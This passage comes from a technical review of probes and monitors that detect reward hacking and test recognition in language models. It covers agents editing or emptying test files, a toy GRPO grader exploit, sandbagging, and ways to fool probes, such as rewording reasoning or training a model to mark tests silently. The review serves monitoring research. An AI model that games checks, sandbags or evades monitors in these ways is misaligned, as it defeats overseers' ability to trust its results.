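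The remaining explanation may be that successful shortcuts look more like honest work than failed ones do, which could reverse the ranking. For example, a probe might give 2 points for a complete program and 1 point for altered tests. A successful shortcut that has both scores 3, an honest program scores 2, and an attempt that empties the test file and includes no program scores 1. The probe ranks every successful shortcut above every honest program, as it was trained to do, but ranks the emptied test file last. In about 4,100 of the 13,481 attempts with editable tests, the model emptied the test file and wrote no program, so these attempts could have had a large effect on the results.

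Probes trained on attempts are worse at detecting successes. On the success label, the probes in the first table had AUROCs between 0.721 and 0.819. This is expected, because they also give high scores to failed attempts, which the success label counts as negative. If a problem has 10 successes, 30 failed attempts and 60 honest trajectories, a perfect detector of attempts doesn't separate successes from failed attempts, so its AUROC for successes is (60 + 15)/90 = 0.83. The measurements are also imprecise, since the 333 successes came from only 20 problems, and 80% of the successes came from three of those.

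### When most shortcuts succeed

With read-only tests, about 79% of the attempts succeeded, so the two labels usually matched. Training on success labels hurt detection much less here. The ensemble detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.945 when trained on successes and 0.996 when trained on attempts. MultiMax reached 0.997 with either label.

The difference was larger among trajectories that failed the visible tests. In this group, the ensemble separated attempts from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.840 when trained on success labels and 0.990 when trained on attempt labels. Success labels are therefore an acceptable substitute only if most shortcuts succeed or the probe performs well despite the wrong labels, and researchers usually won't know whether either condition holds until they have labelled some attempts.

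Whether a trajectory passed is another confound, because most shortcuts with read-only tests passed and most honest trajectories failed. Checking only for a pass gives an AUROC of 0.742. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with passing trajectories only. The ensemble, MultiMax and self-report probes still had AUROCs of at least 0.993, so they weren't just detecting a pass.

A probe also works better when its training data includes the kinds of cheating it is meant to detect. MultiMax and a probe that used only the last token were trained only on data with editable tests, where nearly all the shortcuts tampered with the test file. MultiMax still detected cheating in the program with an AUROC of 0.959, but the last-token probe scored 0.592. Adding examples of cheating in the program raised both scores to at least 0.995, with almost no loss in detecting test tampering.

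Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with editable tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the detectors they tried again did poorly at identifying attempts when trained on success labels, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70, compared with 0.84 to 0.995 when trained on attempt labels. But the activation probes were less impressive than in Qwen. MultiMax had an AUROC of 0.920, lower than the 0.942 from simply checking whether the model had edited the test file.

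### Scoring before the answer is finished

MultiMax and the self-report probe can both score an unfinished answer. In the version closest to MultiMax, the self-report probe takes the full conversation, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and reads the activations at the last token. The added text is always the same, so the probe can't use the wording at that position to detect cheating.

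Jiang and colleagues compared them on unfinished answers by replaying stored trajectories and stopping partway through the final turn. They reused the probes they had used for complete turns, without refitting.

| Share of final turn | MultiMax, editable tests | Self-report, editable tests | MultiMax, read-only tests | Self-report, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.623 | 0.517 |
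| 25% | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.716 | 0.599 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.879 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.924 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

With editable tests, the early scores may partly reflect what the model had already done, rather than being pure predictions. Both probes could use information from earlier turns, and one tenth of the way through the final turn, the trajectory was already 52% complete on average. The model may have tampered with the tests in an earlier turn and been about to do it again. With read-only tests, the scores start much closer to chance and rise as the model writes the program.

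The experiment measures time from the end of the turn, not from the moment of cheating, so a score taken 75% of the way through the turn could come after the model has written the line that prints the expected output. Such a score could still help a developer stop the answer before the code runs, but it doesn't show that the probe detects a plan to cheat.

On complete turns, the self-report probes did slightly better than MultiMax. Over both conditions, their AUROCs were 0.990 with the full conversation and 0.993 with only the final files, compared with 0.987 for MultiMax. Combining the activation probes with simple features of the final files raised the AUROC to 0.997 without another pass through the model. These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Jiang and colleagues estimated that errors in unchecked labels could change them by about 0.006.

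### Prompts that invited cheating

The high AUROCs come from prompts that encouraged shortcuts. In both main prompts, Jiang and colleagues told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only prompt they also told it that printing the expected outputs would count as success. They added that permission after the model did not cheat in any of 160 trajectories without it. A probe trained this way might detect obedience to an instruction, and cheating without permission might produce different activations.

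To test this, they removed the encouragement but kept the same probes. With editable tests, the model still took shortcuts in 593 of 3,040 trajectories (19.5%), compared with 16.3% under the original prompt. Being able to edit the tests was therefore enough for the model to take shortcuts. The probes worked about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.978 for MultiMax. However, the threshold that had flagged 1% of honest trajectories in the main test set now flagged 3%.

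With read-only tests and the permission removed, the 4,000 trajectories contained only the 37 shortcuts mentioned earlier. At the same threshold, MultiMax caught 73% of these and flagged 0.1% of the honest trajectories. That is about 27 correct alarms and 4 false ones, far fewer false alarms than a 1% rate would have produced. But the 37 shortcuts came from only 10 problems, so the catch rate could be quite different on others.

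The experiments also cover only two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and one kind of programming task. The labels are based on the final files, so a model that tampers with the tests in its first turn and restores them later would count as honest. The human check of 305 trajectories makes widespread labelling errors unlikely, but it is too small to measure the error rate for rare kinds of shortcut.

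## Control tests and comparison with reading the output

Even a probe trained on carefully labelled cheating can get a high AUROC without being useful. The score may be due to chance on a small test set, or the probe may recognise the programming problem instead of the cheating. The probe may also detect real cheating that anyone could see by reading the output. Different control tests rule out each of these possibilities.

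### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples, then refit and retest the probe. The shuffled labels have no relation to the activations, so an AUROC well above 0.5 must come from luck or from a flaw in the procedure, such as choosing settings on the test data.

Researchers need to compare a probe with ones trained on shuffled labels because a probe with more weights than examples can fit any labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that uses only 100 prompts to predict one type of response from activations with 8,192 entries. The researchers therefore measured accuracy only on prompts left out of training, and repeated the entire procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. If no shuffled run matches the real accuracy, the estimated probability of getting a result that good by luck is (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005.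 If researchers report the best layer, they should also use the best layer from each shuffled run in the comparison.

Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound. If cheating attempts are longer than honest ones, a probe that detects length does well with the real labels and falls to 0.5 with shuffled ones, just as a probe for cheating would.

Some controls can't fail. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video and text, applies a probe to the input to the first layer at the last token position. The token there is the same in all the cases being compared, so the AUROC has to be exactly 0.5. This result confirms that the code works, but it isn't evidence that the probe detects the right thing.

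### Control tasks and splits by problem

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence, for instance. A probe can only solve this task by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then computed

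selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, cut to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network and linear probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Probes on ELMo's second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on the first, but more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

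Control tasks show whether a probe can succeed by memorising a tag for each word, which shuffled labels miss. In a control task, "dog" has the same tag in every sentence, so a probe that memorises the tag can also get it right in new sentences. Memorising doesn't help after shuffling, because the tag for "dog" then varies from sentence to sentence.

Other researchers dispute how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74% on a control task and about 94% on the real one, and argues that the control score doesn't reflect the probe alone, because the activations may contain the information the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic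 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which accounts for how hard the labels are to learn. Low selectivity therefore suggests that memorisation could explain a result, but doesn't prove that it does.

For a coding agent, the natural control task gives each programming problem a random label. If a probe trained on some attempts can predict these labels for other attempts at the same problems, it can identify the problems. When trained on the real labels, it could then memorise which problems tend to produce cheating. Splitting the data by problem prevents this because the test problems are all new. Their random labels are independent of the training data, so the expected AUROC on the control task is 0.5.

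A probe can still detect something more general than the problem, such as difficulty, when the data is split by problem. Shuffling labels only among attempts at the same problem can reveal this. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard problem, a probe that only detected difficulty had an AUROC of 0.90 over all the attempts. Ordinary shuffling lowers this to about 0.5, which makes the probe look like a good detector of cheating. Shuffling within each problem leaves the AUROC at 0.90 because each problem keeps the same number of cheats. This shows that the score can't come from telling cheating and honest attempts apart.

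*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to test probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detect more than the position.

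### Random directions

Another control replaces the probe's weights with random numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports this test for directions meant to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. In all six models, random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer, while the trained directions reached 0.7 or more.

The useful measurement from random directions is the spread of their AUROCs. Their average would be 0.5 for any data, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.8 has an opposite with an AUROC of 0.2, and both are equally likely to be drawn. The AUROCs stayed in a narrow band around 0.5 in these models, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953 in Anthropic's sleeper agent. When random directions can do that well, the success of a trained direction is weak evidence that the sentences used to build it mattered.

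A narrow band still doesn't show what the trained direction represents. For example, test prompts and ordinary conversations also differ in format, and a direction that detects format would pass this control.

### Baselines that see only the text

Researchers can test whether activations are needed by training a second classifier on the text alone. This classifier often uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares such a classifier with a probe on activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.97 for judging whether a text is positive or negative, while the text classifier had 0.83. Phrases like "not bad" help explain the gap, because their meaning depends on how the words combine.

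This comparison requires a text classifier trained on a fair amount of data. In the same study, the text classifier's AUROC for detecting toxic text was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe can therefore seem to add information when the text classifier was just trained on too few labels.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe clearly beat word counts, and combining a probe with a language-model monitor often worked better than using either alone. However, one combination did much worse than the probe alone.

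### A real signal that adds nothing

A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, shows how a probe can pass the shuffled-label test and still be useless. A researcher used GRPO to train the model to work out arithmetic expressions from left to right, but planted a bug in the grader so that it accepted the correct answer and also the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it accepted both −5 and 55.

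At first the model never found the bug, so training had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then put the wrong answer in the prompt as the result of "a previous attempt", added a worked example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the share of correct answers fell from 64% to zero, and the model was copying the wrong answer almost every time.

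The researcher then fitted logistic regression probes to the activations, using different prompts for training and testing, and compared them with simpler checks:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation of the answer, best layer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the answer | AUROC 0.996 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.565 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |
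| Size of the answer alone | AUROC 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own output | AUROC 0.91 |
| Checking whether the answer matches the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

The gap between 0.998 and 0.54 shows that the probe detected a real signal. But changing minus signs to plus signs makes the answer larger, so the answer's size is almost as informative as the probe. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identifies every hack, so the probe cannot improve on that check.

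The probe didn't give an early warning either. A copied answer is only a few tokens long, so its first few tokens already contain the number. Before the model wrote anything, the AUROC was 0.565, barely above the result for shuffled labels. Whether the model would copy may not have been determined until it sampled its answer, or the information may have been present in a form or place that this probe couldn't detect.

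A probe's value depends on how well it detects the hacks that other checks miss. Suppose a text check catches 90 of 100 hacks without flagging any of 100 honest attempts. If a probe ranks those 90 hacks above every honest attempt but ranks the other 10 at random, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. It still adds nothing to the text check, because it is at chance on the 10 hacks that the text check missed. A probe that separated those 10 from the honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.80 would be more useful. Researchers can measure this by computing the AUROC only among cases with the same text-check result, or by testing whether the two scores together beat the text check alone on new data.

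Someone had to know about the hack to write the string match. Training the probe required the same knowledge, because its training labels marked which answers were hacks.

The researcher also tried to produce a subtler hack by requiring at least four lines of working, without checking whether they were correct. The model could have written fake steps that led to the planted number, but the hack rate stayed near zero and correct answers rose from 78% to 91%. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, and this model almost never faked its working.

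These results come from one small model, one artificial task and single training runs, so they don't show that hacks in gradable tasks are always easy to see. A larger model might produce the fake working that this one didn't. The near-total switch to copying may also have left few honest answers for testing the probe. In the larger coding experiments, Jiang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.987 using activations, 0.985 using simple features of the final files, and 0.997 using both.

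### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor has to use a threshold, so researchers often report the share of hacks it catches when the threshold is set to flag a fixed share of honest attempts, such as 5%. Monitors with similar AUROC can differ greatly on this measure.

For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for ways to pass the checks on command-line tasks without doing the work, and collected 3,632 hacks. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each transcript looked. When it could read the agent's reasoning, it achieved an AUROC of 0.97 and caught 82% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the agent's messages removed, leaving only its commands and their results, the AUROC fell only to 0.92, but GPT-5.4 caught just 44% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate.

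The two measures can diverge because AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a hack with an honest attempt. Suppose one detector ranks 90% of hacks above all honest attempts and the other 10% below. A second detector ranks 10% of honest attempts above all hacks and the other 90% below. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but the first can catch 90% of hacks with no false alarms, while the second must flag 10% of honest attempts before it catches any hacks.

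### A probe that reads transcripts

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used the same collection to test a detector that needs less compute. They trained a separate network with about 14 million parameters, called an encoder, to turn each transcript into a list of 128 numbers. The training placed transcripts close together if they matched on whether the agent was told to hack, whether it hacked and whether it got the reward. Their linear probe is a logistic regression fitted to these 128 numbers rather than to the agent's own activations.

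The original transcripts of hacks contained the instruction to hack, and a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions had an AUROC of about 0.97. Belenky and colleagues therefore used versions in which a language model had rewritten the agent's messages to remove references to hacking. They also dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten transcripts because the agent still seemed to mention its assignment. No task appears in both the training and test data.

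| Detector | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, all 690 test transcripts | 0.947 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 judge, 442 transcripts | 0.951 | 71% |
| Probe, same 442 transcripts | 0.965 | 91% |
| Probe, reasoning removed for testing | 0.621 | 9% |
| Probe with an encoder trained without reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |

The 442 transcripts leave out agents that were told to hack but didn't get a reward by hacking. The judge gave these agents a median suspicion score of 0.94, so counting them as honest would have lowered its results. Belenky and colleagues describe them as having refused to hack, but about half got no reward, and some of those may have tried to hack and failed. If so, the labels have the same problem as the success labels in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where failed attempts counted as honest.

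The probe had an advantage because it was trained on transcripts from the same three models and the same collection, while the judge only received a prompt. The rewriting could also have helped the probe, because the dataset's description mentions rewritten messages only for the hacks, and the encoder may have learned to recognise the style of the model that rewrote them. Rewriting the honest transcripts in the same way would test this, and a word-count baseline on the cleaned text would show how much of the signal is in the vocabulary.

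Belenky and colleagues estimate that the probe costs about one ten-thousandth as much as the judge, but they didn't measure this. They compared a judge's list price of roughly one cent per transcript with the cost of the electricity their encoder would use on a laptop, about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Only the list price includes a company's hardware costs and profit, though the probe would probably still be far cheaper under a fairer comparison.

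The encoder costs little to run, but it depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Removing that reasoning at test time lowered the AUROC to 0.621. A new encoder trained without reasoning reached 0.763, so part of the drop came from giving the original encoder a kind of text it hadn't trained on. The commands and their results therefore contain some evidence of hacking, but the new encoder picked up much less of it than the judge did.

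An agent could also evade the probe by changing how it describes its work. A language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 detected hacks into neutral technical language without changing the commands, and the probe then missed seven. In a short artificial sequence built to look honest, changing one token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877.

### Why most alarms can be false

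The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common cheating is, which is known as the base rate. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts, and a detector catches 99% of cheating attempts and flags 1% of honest ones. In 10,000 attempts:

- 100 are cheating, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the detector also flags 99 of them.

Half of the 198 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector makes the right decision on 99% of both kinds of attempt. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are cheating, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate,

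share of alarms that are correct = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The table shows the results of this formula for the same detector and for one that performs as Belenky and colleagues' probe did on the full test set.

| Share of attempts that are cheating | Correct alarms, 99% detection and 1% false alarms | Correct alarms, 83% detection and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 92% | 65% |
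| 1% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen cheating attempt higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate of cheating. A probe can have the same AUROC in every row of this table even though the share of its alarms that are correct falls from nearly all to almost none.

Base rates also vary too much to carry over from one setting to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models on two existing tests of reward hacking. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and at most 2% in the other. The paper's own test planted solutions and test files where the agent could find them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning, 15.9% when it warned against hacking in general, and 5.7% when it warned about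 an information leak. If a detector kept its 83% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms would be 90% with no warning, 76% with the general warning and 50% with the warning about a leak.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. The comparison with the judge included 219 honest transcripts, so the 5% threshold depended on about 11 of them. Even a detector that flagged none of the 219 could still have a false-alarm rate above 1%. To show that a detector is accurate enough to use when cheating is rare, researchers need thousands of honest attempts as well as enough cheating ones.

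Whether it is good enough for 50% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. A person checking transcripts would have to read only 198 instead of 10,000, and would miss only one cheating attempt. Automatically discarding every flagged attempt would throw out 99 honest ones. A second detector could check the alarms first. If it also flags 1% of honest attempts and its errors are independent of the first detector's, only about one of the 99 false alarms would remain, but most of them could remain if both detectors react to the same unusual but honest code.

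## Probes for whether a model recognises a test

A model can recognise a test without gaming it, but it can only behave differently in tests if it recognises them. A reliable probe for recognition could therefore show which test results might not hold in ordinary use.

A probe can look for signs that a model recognises a test by reading its activations while it processes the original prompt. Asking the model whether it is being tested would suggest that it is. Labelling the examples is hard because researchers know which prompts came from a test, but not which ones the model took for a test.

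### Directions from six datasets

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 80 layers. They used six sets of contrasting examples. In the set they eventually relied on, each example asks the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as options labelled A and B. The positive version ends with the letter for "Yes" and the negative version with the letter for "No". They balanced the letters so that the direction wouldn't represent the letter itself. Subtracting one version's average activations from the other's gave one direction per layer for each set, or 480 in total.

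To score a prompt, they multiplied each token's activation by the direction and averaged over the tokens. They tested the directions on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains prompts from tests and from ordinary use, and kept the best layer for each of the six sets. The six probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, and the yes-or-no probe, from layer 23, reached 0.816. On the same data, random directions reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598.

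These baselines make it unlikely that the yes-or-no probe detects only length or punctuation, but they don't rule out other differences, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question. The best of the other directions scored 0.829 and came from the difference between correct and incorrect answers to SAD questions, not between tests and ordinary use. A direction from a set called Truthful Statements scored 0.795. If directions for correctness or truth separate the prompts about as well, the yes-or-no probe's 0.816 is weak evidence that it represents being tested.

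Nguyen and colleagues then applied the yes-or-no probe to four datasets meant to reveal deception. It classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading dataset as tests, but only 37% in another dataset, whose short entries resemble real situations. They conclude that many safety tests may look artificial to the model. But they also noticed that the prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. Some requests from real users that resembled maths benchmarks, such as finding the least common values in a list, also got high scores.

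Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the directions affected behaviour. The model correctly answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and 15.6% when instructed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a statement about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model doesn't use this representation to sandbag. It may not have needed to recognise a test, since the prompt already included the instruction to underperform.

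### Choosing the layer on the test data

Nguyen and colleagues both chose the layer and measured the AUROC on SAD, so luck may have raised the score slightly. But luck can't explain a score of 0.816, because with 200 prompts of each kind, the best of 80 independent probes that guessed at random would reach only about 0.57.

A more serious problem is that the selection favours whichever layer best separates these particular prompts, whatever the reason. Suppose one layer represents whether a prompt looks like a multiple-choice question and has an AUROC of 0.82 on SAD, while another represents whether the model has classified the prompt as a test and has an AUROC of 0.75. Selecting on SAD would pick the first layer. On data where tests and ordinary requests have the same layout, that layer's AUROC would fall to 0.5, while the other's might stay at 0.75. Collecting more SAD prompts wouldn't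 help, because the difference in layout would remain.

They also used SAD to set the classification threshold, choosing the one that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. They then kept the layer and threshold fixed when testing on other datasets, where the yes-or-no probe generalised best. These results are better evidence than the SAD score, but most of the datasets again came from either benchmarks or real users' requests, so a probe that detects benchmark layout could also generalise across them.

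### Does recognition increase with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same yes-or-no examples and SAD prompts to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that evaluation awareness follows a power law, so each doubling of model size multiplies awareness by the same factor. They propose using this relation to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

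Their measure of awareness is the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC of the best layer. By this measure, an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8, even though a probe at 0.2 usually ranks ordinary requests as more test-like than tests. The measure also can't exceed 0.5, so a power law must eventually fail. If a model scored 0.3 and the score rose by 25% with each tenfold increase in size, the predicted score would pass 0.5 after three such increases.

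Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best-scoring layer is more likely to yield a high score by chance. The effect is small. With 200 prompts of each kind, going from 20 to 80 independent, uninformative layers would raise the best distance by only about 0.015.

The choice of models is a bigger weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen2.5 models out of the main analysis because of unusual results, in which awareness didn't increase with size. They link these results to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. The other models they name are five from the Gemma family, two each from Llama and Phi, and GPT-OSS-20B, so the evidence for a trend within a family comes mostly from Gemma. The largest Gemma model departed from that family's pattern. The results suggest that the probe often works better in larger models, but they don't support a reliable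 forecast.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the peak score also depended on the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. The default template gave a much higher peak than two alternatives with the same model and questions.

### The test or its format

Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four options, while messages to chatbots are freer in form. A probe trained to separate the two could learn the layout and still get nearly every case right. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this possibility by varying a prompt's purpose and format separately.

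The experiment uses four groups of prompts:

- Benchmark questions in their usual format, from three collections of knowledge, science and maths problems.
- Opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue. These stand in for tests in a casual format.
- First messages that real users sent to a chatbot.
- Some of the same messages, which a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

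The ordinary messages were originally shorter than the benchmark questions, with a median of 113 characters against 248. Devbunova selected messages so that the two groups had similar lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each. She trained logistic regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe on only benchmark questions and ordinary messages, and a second probe on all four groups so that format no longer indicated the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

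| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual opening lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is almost perfect on the two groups it was trained to separate, but averaged over all four groups it is right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. The results are similar at every layer reported, so choosing another layer wouldn't help. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responds to layout rather than formal language.

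The effect initially looked smaller because the language model had added answers to some of the rewritten questions. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests, but the share rose to about 95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

Devbunova's experiment shows that high accuracy at telling benchmark questions from ordinary messages is poor evidence that a probe detects more than format. It affects the earlier results less directly, because Nguyen and colleagues built their yes-or-no direction from pairs that contained the same question, so benchmark format should have cancelled out in the subtraction. Format could still have helped the direction separate their test data, and Devbunova didn't test that direction on the four groups.

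Devbunova acknowledges that the experiment also doesn't show that the model fails to recognise tests. Format is often good evidence of a test. A person given a question with four lettered options would also suspect a test, even if the question had been rewritten from an ordinary request. If the model makes the same mistake, a probe that classifies the rewritten messages as tests correctly detects what the model inferred, even though it is wrong about their origin. The labels record only each prompt's origin, so they can't distinguish such a probe from one that detects only format.

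The casual lines from MuTual have the opposite problem. They come from a benchmark, but the opening line of a conversation may contain no sign of that, so it isn't clear that a model should recognise it as a test. The second probe's perfect score on these lines may only mean that they differ in style from real users' messages. It could also be separating genuine benchmark questions from rewritten ones by detecting the rewriting model's style. Neither probe classified any of the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers use both collections to test safety. Training on all four groups removed one confound but did not produce a general detector of tests.

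### Directions from descriptions of the situation

Another way to avoid the format confound is to build a direction from statements about the situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs that Hua and colleagues wrote in 2025. One pair contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The paper describes the two sides of each pair as the same task with only the framing changed, but the pairs are single lines with no task attached. The two sides are closely matched in length and style, so neither looks more like a benchmark question.

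The lines in each pair still differ in more than whether a test is taking place. In 11 of the 16 pairs, the line about ordinary use contains "real", "genuine", "authentic" or "actual", and none of the lines about tests do. One pair simply contrasts a real scenario with a fake one. The direction could therefore represent whether something is real, or whether the model is dealing with a person.

The study tested these directions on six models from four families, using prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Every model had a layer with an AUROC above 0.7, but the AUROC was below chance at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models. The prompts from the two sources also differ in topic, style and length, so the test isn't necessarily well matched even if the training pairs are.

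Results for one model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, suggest that these differences matter. Probes at the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. The earliest layers have done little processing, so the signal there more likely comes from simple features of the text than from a judgement about the situation.

When the researchers averaged the score over all tokens instead, Nemotron's middle layers separated the prompts, but in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.3. Accuracy was also below chance when they set the threshold using two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The direction thus placed MASK on the opposite side of ordinary conversations from those two benchmarks, although a direction that represents being tested should place all three on the same side.

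The Olmo developers released checkpoints from different stages of training, which made it possible to check when the separation appears. It was already present in the base models, before training to follow instructions, and became clearer afterwards. A base model learns to predict text from many sources, and distinguishing benchmark questions from chat messages helps it do so. The early separation may therefore reflect the type of text more than recognition of a test.

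If the probe's score measured recognition, models might mention a test more often on prompts with test-like scores. GPT-5.4 judged how strongly each of 3,000 answers per model showed awareness of a test. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer, and in four of the six models random directions correlated at least as strongly. This isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness. The ratings also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. A second judge with looser instructions found awareness in 57% to 67% of the answers from the instruction-trained Olmo models, compared with 3% to 6% for the first. Most of the extra cases were about playing an assigned role.

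### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Counting how often models mention a test has become less informative as they mention it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

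To study models that recognise a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional "X100" series of models that do this. The trained model added the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. They then trained it on edited transcripts that kept the symbol in the answer and removed this reasoning.

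Afterwards, the model reasoned that a question looked like a test in 3.4% of the cases checked, down from 10.1% in the original model. Statements that the user was testing it fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The table shows how often the symbol appeared in the model's answers. In each condition, a system prompt told the model it belonged to the X100 series.

| Prompts | No further statement | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Not currently being evaluated" |
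|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real users' requests | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks with tools | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The symbol gives each answer its own label, so researchers no longer have to assume that a model recognises every benchmark question and no ordinary request. They can compare prompts from the same dataset, such as WildChat prompts that led to the symbol and WildChat prompts that didn't. A probe that only distinguishes one dataset from another would score 0.5 on this comparison.

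Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten probes to the original model, which had never learned what the symbol means. Four were contrastive directions from written descriptions, including one from the same 16 pairs by Hua and colleagues. The other six came from passages where the original model reasoned about being tested. The positive examples were activations just before it wrote a sentence about being tested, and the negatives were activations before other sentences of similar length and format. Donnelly and colleagues chose the layers using the original model and separate benchmarks, without using the new model's labels.

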